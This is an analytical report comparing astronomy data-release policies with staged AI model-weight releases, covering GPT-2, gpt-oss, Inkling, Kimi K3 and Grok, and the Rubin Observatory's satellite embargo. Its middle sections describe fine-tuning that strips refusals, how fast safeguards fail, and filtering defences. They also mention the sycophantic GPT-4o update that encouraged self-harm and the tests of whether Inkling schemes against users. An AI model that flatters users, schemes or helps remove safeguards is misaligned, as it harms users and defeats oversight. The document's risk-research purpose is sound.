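Supporters also see a benefit in checking results privately. *Getting Ready for LISA* (2020), which considers data policies for a planned gravitational-wave observatory in space, notes that internal review could stop other astronomers from wasting time on false detections, which are most likely early in a mission, before scientists fully understand the detectors. This is a good reason to check data before releasing it, but a weaker reason to let members write papers with it in the meantime.

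NASA's *Scientific Information Policy for the Science Mission Directorate* (2022) bans exclusive access to data from the agency's missions but allows up to six months for calibration and validation. When NASA proposed the change, several astronomers told Physics Today that it would hurt researchers who can't work quickly (*NASA science moves toward greater sharing of data and software*, 2022). Gerard Williger of the University of Louisville, who had a heavy teaching load and a graduate student who did research on the side, said six months would not be enough if data arrived at the start of the academic year.

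Williger was talking about observations that scientists propose and win in open competition, where exclusive access protects a small team's idea from larger groups. Sloan's proprietary period helps small institutions less, because they have to pay to benefit from it. Physics Today found little opposition to immediately releasing data from broad surveys, which are much more like Sloan. Chris Lintott, a co-founder of Galaxy Zoo, wanted to keep exclusive periods for observations where scientists choose particular targets, to prevent "freeloading", but thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the dangers.

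The change is gradual. NASA's *SMD Science Information Policy (SPD-41a)*, a set of answers updated in March 2026, says that the policy applies to new missions and that NASA will consider older ones case by case. The James Webb Space Telescope is an especially difficult case because NASA's agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies provide for a year of exclusive access, according to *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data*. STScI's *JWST Key Policies* still gives smaller Webb projects 12 months by default and large ones none. For the Hubble Space Telescope, STScI's *Extensions of Exclusive Access Period* gives smaller projects six months and large ones none.

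Hubble also provides some evidence about what exclusive access achieves. It used to offer up to 12 months, but later cut the limit to six. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) found that the cut had no clear effect on how long projects took to produce a first paper. Under the six-month limit, half of projects had a first paper within about 1.6 years of their last observation. Exclusive access had usually ended long before then, but the team that proposed the observations was still typically the first to publish.

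This suggests that preparation gives a team more of an advantage than exclusive access does. The *Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope-Astrophysics Focused Telescope Assets WFIRST-AFTA 2015 Report* (2015) reached the same conclusion after finding no strong link between proprietary periods and prompt publication. It added that teams with large projects were often willing to give up exclusive access.

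The evidence is less useful for judging Sloan's need for money. Astronomers don't have to buy into Hubble to use it, so NASA can drop exclusive access without losing membership fees. A wealthy donor can also fund a telescope without relying on such fees. *The Lazuli Space Observatory* (2026) describes a planned telescope, part of the philanthropically funded Schmidt Observatory System, that will release data openly without long proprietary periods. Sloan also has foundation and government support, but it relies on membership fees as well.

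## How have AI developers released model weights in stages?

The Sloan survey makes the public wait partly because its members have paid for early access. AI developers can have a similar motive, since a company that keeps a model's weights private can charge everyone who uses it. A developer may also hold a model back because it fears misuse or the model isn't ready. These reasons are worth separating, because a delay that protects sales isn't evidence that delays prevent harm.

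The best-documented staged release of an AI model is still one of the oldest, OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019.

### Smaller models first

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. It came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and the larger versions generally wrote more convincingly. OpenAI used the time between releases to study the risks and benefits, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

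| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A report on the process, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A stronger detector, an updated report |

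The credibility scores come from a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, who asked people to rate text from different versions. Going from 355 million parameters to 774 million raised the score by 0.65, but roughly doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives this small increase as a reason for publishing the largest version. The survey also found that readers often noticed mistakes in the text but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, so the model's inaccuracy was not much of a safeguard.

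Other partners looked for specific kinds of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI also tried to build software that could recognise GPT-2's writing. Its first detector was 88% accurate on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November a better detector had reached about 95% on the largest model. OpenAI thought this was still too low to rely on alone, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had said a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. On a website with 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag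 495 posts by real people.

Much of this evidence could have been gathered without releasing the smaller models to the public. By August OpenAI had arranged for four research groups to analyse the full-size model privately, and it also ran its own tests. The public releases mainly showed whether people would misuse the smaller versions. OpenAI had said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans for the largest, but by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers.

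The private agreements resembled the Sloan survey's arrangements for external collaborators. A partner could use GPT-2 only for an approved purpose and could not pass it on. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, slightly more notice than Sloan required. OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds. Even so, a partner hoping to get the next model might hesitate to embarrass the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it over unflattering findings.

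Some researchers thought that holding back large models hurt defenders. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had built GROVER, a similar system that could both write fake news and detect it. Their largest version recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy, and they argued that this supported releasing large generators. OpenAI replied that a release also helps people who want to misuse the model. Some evidence supported OpenAI's position, since its best detector used a different kind of model that can't write text the way GPT-2 does. OpenAI needed examples of GPT-2's writing to train the detector. It had published a set of such examples in May without releasing the larger models, so defenders can sometimes get much of what they need from a model's outputs.

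Another objection was that other people could build the same model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, including Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who called their account "We replicated GPT-2 because you can too". OpenAI admitted that it had been unsure how quickly this would happen and was largely unable to find out how far other groups' efforts had got. But its example influenced some other developers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the GROVER team adopted similar staged releases, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its own text generator.

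By November other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The delay had begun as a safety measure, but its last few months were partly a demonstration. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) poked fun at the earlier alarm. The absence of known misuse doesn't show whether the alarm was justified, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous or the precautions may have worked. OpenAI expected staging to affect mainly attackers of low and moderate skill.

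### Hosted access before weights

The term "staged release" has become vaguer since then. According to *Staged release*, an online post, it first meant releasing weaker weights first, but came to mean almost any cautious launch of a hosted model, such as admitting only a few users at first or switching off fine-tuning. The post is sceptical that this matters much for small improvements in capability, or for a developer that is already good at testing its models and monitoring their use. But in its view, no developer was doing all of that very well, and staging would become more important once models could enable catastrophic misuse.

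Hosted access can also be a step towards releasing weights, provided the weights stay secret in the meantime. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version became available. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers, and unauthorised copies soon spread online. OpenAI had already noted with GPT-2 that each extra partner made a leak or a hack more likely.

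The fullest plan for moving from hosting to weights is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Thinking Machines is an AI company that has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It describes several kinds of access that a developer could open in turn:

- Hosted use for a limited group. This can serve as a defender-first window, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
- Hosted use for everyone, with monitoring. The developer can see how people try to misuse the model while it can still cut them off.
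- Hosted fine-tuning. Users train the model on their own data without receiving the weights, and vetted defenders can use this to build tools that detect attacks.
- Access to the model's internal workings for vetted safety researchers, who can study how its safeguards fail.
- Weights that anyone can download.

Each step is supposed to produce evidence about whether the next is safe and to give other people time to prepare. Thinking Machines adds that the steps must be quick, because what defenders learn from a model goes out of date as AI improves. It also says the sequence does not automatically end with open weights, whereas Sloan publishes by default.

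Hosted fine-tuning gives users a lot of what they want from open weights. They can choose the data, the measure of success and the training method, while the company can still monitor use and revoke access. This stage is riskier than ordinary hosted use, because fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that a user couldn't reach by asking questions. Thinking Machines runs a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a business interest in this stage as well as a safety argument for it. A developer in that position could keep a model at this stage indefinitely and still make money.

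The plan doesn't yet set rules for moving between steps. Thinking Machines hasn't decided what evidence would justify going further, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether society is ready, though it promises a more detailed framework. Until that framework exists, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is delaying a release to run a safety test or to sell the model at a better time.

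Inkling's own release offers little evidence of how the steps would work. Thinking Machines gave outside testers early access, but its account of the release mostly covers testing and mentions no period of limited public use. The company first ran its own tests of whether the models had dangerous knowledge in areas such as chemistry, biology and hacking, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. It also checked how they handled harmful requests in 17 languages, pairing each request with a similar-looking harmless one. Comparing the responses shows whether a model can recognise harm or just refuses anything that sounds alarming.

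Four outside organisations then examined Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme against its users or sabotage their work. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of dangerous abilities, because anyone with the weights could fine-tune them the same way.

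None of this revealed abilities meaningfully beyond those of open-weight models already available, so the company released the weights. It cautioned that this standard isn't sufficient by itself, because a model can add to the danger by being easier to use or customise. But its reasoning relied heavily on what other developers had already released.

### Releasing weights after a wait

OpenAI used a similar comparison in 2025, when it prepared its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan on 31 March. The motive for the release was at least partly competitive. Two months earlier, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, 2025).

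OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June, Altman gave a technical reason, an unexpected breakthrough that needed more time, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* notes that he never explained what the breakthrough was. In July, about a week before the planned launch, Altman said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, said extra care was needed because this model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

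The two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

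The researchers first trained the model further to remove its refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to search the web for help with biology problems and to spot errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave it 264 puzzles like those used in security competitions.

The biology training worked fairly well. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran separate tests with OpenAI, in which the altered model was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5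 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

The hacking results were much weaker. Training improved the model's scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, if at all, and neither it nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Many of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. These results were reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about later models, because a developer could fix those faults just by making a model better at ordinary work. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser.

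OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open models without substantially advancing what they could do. The researchers gave the rival open models no harmful training, so they probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and what its rivals could do after such training. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

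A bigger problem is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each scoring three points above the previous best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the last model scores 30 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering the absolute risk as well as the increase. Sloan didn't need such a rule because releasing star positions doesn't make the next release more dangerous.

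It's not certain that these were the tests for which OpenAI delayed the launch. The paper says the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss but doesn't mention the delay. The dates fit, though. The comparison included Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025, so the researchers must have done some of the work that month or in early August. SecureBio finished its part before K2 came out.

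The wait for the weights was much shorter for Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, promised to release the weights, and did so on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes.

The reason for the 11-day gap is unclear. The gap was probably too short for much research into misuse, which according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. But it gave Moonshot a brief period with little or no competition. Once the weights were out, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, mostly at the same price as Moonshot.

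K3's licence also suggests that Moonshot was thinking about competitors. A company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Under the previous licence, a large company only had to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product. Moonshot's commercial protection continues after the release, whereas Sloan's members lose almost all their special rights when the data becomes public.

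The stated plan of Elon Musk's company xAI came closest to copying Sloan's proprietary period. xAI released the weights of its first Grok model in 2024. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, and Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months (Dey, 2025, *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*). TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes a pattern of releasing each generation once its replacement is stable. The reason for waiting was commercial, since xAI wanted to sell its newest model and give away the older ones. An old model may well add less risk than a new one, but only because better models have since appeared.

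xAI hasn't kept the promise. When the six months were nearly up, in February 2026, someone asked Musk whether Grok 3 would be made openly available, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly treated this as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated it. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, later reported that the weights still had not appeared. In early December 2026, more than nine months after the target date, xAI's public repositories contain Grok 1 and Grok 2 but not Grok 3.

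Sloan also missed deadlines, but by less, and its agreement with the National Science Foundation covered the timing of releases. Musk made his promise in a social media post, and users had no obvious way to enforce it. Unfulfilled promises are common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the category "Weights promised, not shipped", alongside open and closed, in its chart of the leading models in September.

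### Weights without the rest

A developer that publishes its weights on time may still withhold most of what went into them. The main components are the training data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

A few projects publish their training data, code and checkpoints along with the final weights. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained them on public data in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each model. The Allen Institute for AI has also published all of these for OLMo, which it first released in 2024.

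If a Pythia model recites a passage from a book, a researcher can count how often the passage appears in the training data, find out when the model saw it, and test successive checkpoints to see when the recitation began. A researcher with only the final weights could see the recitation but would have to guess its cause. Pythia's release is much closer to what Sloan offers astronomers, who can trace a galaxy's brightness in the catalogue back to the image it came from.

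Well-known releases rarely go this far. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). This requirement comes from the definition of open source AI that the OSI adopted in 2024, which asks for enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Beside its count, Mozilla prints the OSI's separate ten-point definition of open source software, the standard one, which doesn't mention training data. The same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code.

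Grok 2 is an example of the narrower kind of release. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the final weights as available but finds no training code and no base model, which is the model before it is trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Fortune reported that OpenAI, too, was still keeping the training data and methods behind its most advanced models secret when gpt-oss came out, and called them the company's "crown jewels". That is a commercial reason for secrecy, and it could last as long as the methods remain valuable.

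Developers may also hold back training data for safety, since some of it might itself be dangerous. A more ambitious idea is to leave the dangerous material out of training, so that the weights never contain it. Thinking Machines hopes this will work for biology, where much of the important knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model can't easily deduce. It cites research in which filtering documents made models worse at harmful tasks but left unrelated abilities intact.

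OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data hadn't been cut this way, the two did about equally well on biology. Half of a dataset may be enough for a model to learn the same things. If stricter filtering works, a developer could release a model's general abilities now and withhold the dangerous knowledge, which would be more useful than dividing releases by size or date.

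Pythia and OLMo are limited precedents for releasing powerful models. Both were well behind the most capable models of their time, so their developers could publish everything without much worry about misuse. They show that full publication is practical and useful to researchers, but not that it would be safe for the most capable models.

### What the documentation leaves out

AI developers have no common standard like the paper that accompanies each Sloan release, and the documents they publish vary enormously.

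The download page for xAI's *Grok 2* is an example of minimal documentation. It lists the size of the weights (42 files totaling about 500 gigabytes) and the hardware needed to run them (eight powerful graphics chips), with instructions to keep retrying if the download fails. It describes Grok 2 only as a model that xAI trained and used in 2024, and includes nothing about its training data, test results or known faults.

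OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is far more informative. It covers the licence, the intended uses, the models' abilities and OpenAI's safety evaluations. Together with the paper by Wallace and colleagues, it gives users a reasonable idea of what gpt-oss can do and what might happen if someone removed its safeguards. A Sloan paper does not need to cover misuse in this way.

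The biggest omission is a record of where the model came from that outsiders could check. Sloan astronomers can look up which software produced a measurement and, if they doubt it, go back to the image. Users of gpt-oss can't examine the training data to find out why the model gives a false answer. OpenAI went a little further with GPT-2, publishing a list of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to its training text, along with a sample of the text.

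Known faults are also harder to describe in a model. The Sloan survey could tell astronomers roughly how many faint objects were missing from DR4, so they could correct for it. OpenAI warned that GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as male and to associate God with Christianity. But it based this on samples of a hundred or more responses to each prompt, and noted that there was no standard way to measure bias. A user would therefore know to be careful, but not how much to correct for the bias.

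It can be unclear which version of a model was tested, a problem that Sloan's numbered releases avoid. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card reports on the version OpenAI released. They say the two had similar abilities but warn that the figures aren't exactly comparable.

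## How does a released model differ from a released catalogue?

AI developers could document their models as carefully as Sloan documents its data. Other differences are much harder to remove because they come from what a model is and what people can do with it.

### Releasing a part

Astronomers can study the galaxies in a tenth of the Sloan map without waiting for the rest, and the next tenth adds more galaxies.

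Astronomical data can be released in very small pieces. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory is a new US-funded telescope in Chile, built to survey the southern sky for ten years. Its first preview of real observations covered only seven fields, each about five times the area of the full moon, according to Rubin Observatory. Rubin also sends alerts when something in the sky changes, which its software detects by comparing each new image with a template made from earlier ones. Alerts can start for a patch of sky as soon as it has a template, whether or not other patches have one. Slides by Blum (2026) describe plans in May to go from 28 patches to 255 in red light, with similar additions in most other colours, and to increase the number of alerts about tenfold.

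A language model doesn't divide up like this. Its weights form layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next one. Someone with only the first tenth of the layers would get unfinished calculations, not answers that are a tenth as good. But holding back only the last tenth might not protect much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, at least in the small models that researchers have studied. A developer that published its weights slice by slice would probably give away very little for a while and then nearly everything at once.

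In practice, a developer can either release complete smaller models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or widen access gradually. Smaller models are a poor equivalent of Sloan's increments because each larger model largely replaces the smaller ones instead of adding to them. Someone who has the largest GPT-2 has little use for the smallest. A harmless small model also doesn't guarantee a harmless large one because, as Casper and colleagues point out, researchers still have no practical theory of how a model's design and training data determine its abilities.

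### Describing and acting

An astronomer can look up a galaxy's brightness in Sloan's catalogue, but still has to think of a question, choose a sample, write the analysis and work out what the result means. A model can do much of this kind of work, including for people who couldn't do it unaided.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A dataset can add to an attacker's knowledge, but a capable model can also supply some of the technical skill and may save time and money.

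People are already misusing open-weight models in ways that have no parallel with a table of redshifts. Modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, and people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Not everyone who downloads such a text model means harm, since safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work.

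Releasing only a model's useful abilities is also difficult. Zhang notes that the biology, chemistry and programming skills that make a model valuable seem to be the same ones that make it dangerous.

### Correcting mistakes

People can copy a catalogue or a model and keep it forever. Old copies of Sloan data do little harm. Someone who uses an outdated release might publish a slightly wrong result, but most astronomers want accurate measurements, so they have good reason to switch to the better version.

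The people a developer worries about most have the opposite incentive. If the developer finds that a released model is dangerous and publishes a safer replacement, anyone who wants the dangerous abilities will keep the old one.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

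Removing a model from the main download sites makes it harder to find. Researchers are also developing ways to trace copies. Some methods hide a recognisable pattern in the weights, and others compare two models' weights to tell whether one descends from the other. These methods could help show how far a model has spread or who is breaking its licence, but they can't disable the copies.

A model can become more capable after its release. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can push its performance well beyond what the developer advertised. A developer therefore has to judge what people might eventually get the model to do, as well as what it can do at release.

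### Removing safeguards

Safeguards within the weights take more effort to remove than separate filters, though usually not much more.

Researchers often measure that effort in fine-tuning steps. In each step, software runs a batch of examples through the model and slightly adjusts its weights. Developers of new safeguards often report that these withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguards, even the best lasted only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens.

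Even well-intentioned fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. When they fine-tuned the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents.

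One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place under a thin "wrapper". More fine-tuning can then bring them back quickly.

Few developers have reported testing a model with its safeguards removed before releasing it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests before release. Thinking Machines has also described such tests for Inkling.

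### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effects of filtering the training data are harder to undo with fine-tuning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full training data and others on versions with fewer documents about biology that someone might misuse.

The researchers had to sort through hundreds of millions of documents, so they started with a quick test. Software looked for terms from a list that another AI model had drawn up, and about 92% of the documents had too few of them to need a closer look. A small language model could then read the rest and decide which were a concern. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

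In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and removed every document the list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. The milder version used the second check in the final part and cleared almost half of the documents flagged there, so the strict filter evidently removed a lot of harmless biology.

The researchers measured the effect with biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing should score about 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this harder version.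 Their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models either.

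This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of weights, but it has several limits:

- **Looking things up.** The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.
- **Cost of an attack.** The longest fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker might be held up more by the need to find the right training text, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.
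- **Size.** The models were small, and the researchers didn't try to make them competitive even with others of their size. Larger models may need more thorough filtering because they can learn more from the same text.
- **Subject.** Filtering seems to work best on a whole area of science. Casper and colleagues doubt that it will work as well on general tendencies such as toxic language, and they consider it an open question for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

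A model's ability to look things up may matter less than it seems, because if a search engine can find the dangerous passage, a person could find and read it without the model. But the model might be better at explaining the passage or combining it with others. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested whether a large model without background knowledge of a subject is much worse at researching it.

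Results also depend on how thorough the filtering is, as OpenAI's disappointing attempt with gpt-oss suggests. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding biology papers rewritten to be full of errors to the training data, but this often raised the model's scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect that the false papers still made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering comes closest to dividing a model into useful parts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could put the missing material in a separate database that the model could access only when serving trusted users. The company could then open the general abilities and the sensitive knowledge to different people at different times. This works much less well once the weights are public, because anyone can connect the model to their own database.

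### Half-steps between hosting and release

A developer might also seek an option between withholding all the weights and publishing them. Casper and colleagues discuss three technical methods, each of which would let people do more than ordinary hosted access allows while the developer monitors for problems. None is ready for the most capable models.

The most flexible option is split deployment, which puts some of a model's layers on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The user can't run the whole model without the server, so the developer can still end their access. So far, most research on split deployment has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' data private.

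Split deployment has two main weaknesses. The first is that attackers might work out the hidden layers from the numbers passed between the user and the server, or train a replacement that behaves similarly. Researchers don't yet know how many layers a developer would need to hide, or which ones, to make these attacks too expensive. Hiding more would be safer but would leave the user with less of the model. The second is that it is slow, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token requires another exchange with the server, so a 500-token answer would need about 500 exchanges.

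Developers could also lock a model to particular secure chips, so that a copied file won't run elsewhere. This would require specialised hardware that many smaller developers and users can't afford.

The third idea is homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model. In principle, users could hold the whole model but run it only on inputs the developer had encrypted. But current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, so even the smallest version of GPT-2 would be too big.

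Hosted fine-tuning is already practical. Casper and colleagues think that a developer using it to prepare for an open release would want to allow harmful training data, to see how people might misuse the weights. They think malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. This seems too optimistic, because someone who wants the weights has a good reason to behave well until the developer releases them.

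### Are astronomical data harmless?

The comparison so far is based on the assumption that nobody can do much harm with a picture of the sky. This is nearly always true, but telescopes also photograph satellites, some of which are secret.

Pan-STARRS1, a survey telescope in Hawaii, began regular observations in May 2010. The US Air Force's research laboratory had supplied about 80% of the money to develop and build the Pan-STARRS system, and in return the Air Force initially required the survey to censor its images. Chambers, Magnier and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Pan-STARRS1 Surveys* that software called Magic searched for possible satellite trails and blanked out a strip around each one, wide enough to stop anyone from calculating the satellite's orbit.

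Nearly everything that Magic removed turned out to be a flaw in the camera's detectors. This was especially unhelpful because the astronomers were still trying to understand those detectors, and the software was removing the evidence. Magnier (2008) had earlier reported in a project note that Magic could run automatically with a "modest" rate of false alarms, but that the Air Force wasn't yet ready to trust it blindly.

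The Air Force dropped the requirement on 12 December 2011. The survey had kept its original images and reprocessed them without the masking, so none of the data it eventually released to the public were censored. But its own scientists, who had paid for the telescope's operation in return for early access to the data, had lost time because the images they got for the first year and a half had holes in them.

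Željko Ivezić, the director of the Rubin Observatory, was keen to avoid a repeat. Rubin is much more powerful, and its alerts could reveal a spy satellite's position to people all over the world within minutes. In the Atlantic article *When a Telescope Is a National-Security Risk*, Andersen (2024) recounts how Ivezić negotiated with a government agency that never identified itself and communicated only through staff at the National Science Foundation.

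Ivezić and his counterparts agreed to treat alerts and full images differently. An alert contains a small cut-out picture of something that has changed, so Rubin can leave out the satellites and send the rest almost immediately. The full images are released unedited after 80 hours. Ivezić had asked for 10 hours, and his counterparts had wanted closer to seven days.

Andersen dates the negotiation to early 2023, but the 80-hour delay is older. In November 2021, Rubin Observatory (2021) planned to make images available within 24 hours. By August 2022, its staff were presenting a "new 80 hours timescale" in *The Rubin Data Products, Abridged* (Graham, 2022). The later talks may have been about other details, or Ivezić may have misremembered the year.

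The $5 million that Andersen reports is also only part of the cost. It was the agency's contribution to an encrypted network for moving the images. O'Mullane, Allbery and colleagues (2023), in *Rubin Observatory Data Security Standards Implementation*, estimated that all the extra security would cost $4.35 million to set up, and another $12.1 million to prepare and run over ten years. The second figure includes $4.8 million for outside security contractors and $3.8 million for staff to keep satellites out of the alerts. This is still a small expense for a telescope that cost about $1 billion.

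### How the Rubin restrictions work now

The screening happens at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California. After each image arrives, Rubin's software sends a list of possible alerts to a service that holds a catalogue of satellite orbits. The service returns the alerts that don't match a satellite, and Rubin Observatory can publish only those.

Rubin also sends no alerts about anything moving faster than 10 degrees a day against the stars. Even a satellite that stays above one point on the Earth moves about 360 degrees a day, so this rule should exclude most satellites that leave a visible trail. It could also block alerts about an asteroid about to hit the Earth. O'Mullane and colleagues therefore planned a secure way to report any such object to the Minor Planet Center, which tracks asteroids.

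Rubin Observatory sent its first 800,000 alerts on the night of 24 February 2026, and anyone in the world can read them. It expects eventually to send up to seven million a night, each within about two minutes of taking the image.

The restrictions on images remain in force. According to Rubin Observatory's *Data access* page, images are embargoed for 80 hours and then available only to scientists and students in the US and Chile and to named members of international teams. The embargo is for security. The second restriction lasts two years and gives certain scientists priority, much like Sloan's proprietary period.

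Security for the embargoed images is far stricter than anything in the rules for Sloan's early data. *Pixel Zone system security plan* (O'Mullane, 2026, updated in August) requires staff to complete special training before they can see an embargoed image, and to repeat it every year. The images stay on encrypted disks in only three places, and nobody may copy them to portable drives. Some users still have access to machines they don't need, according to the plan.

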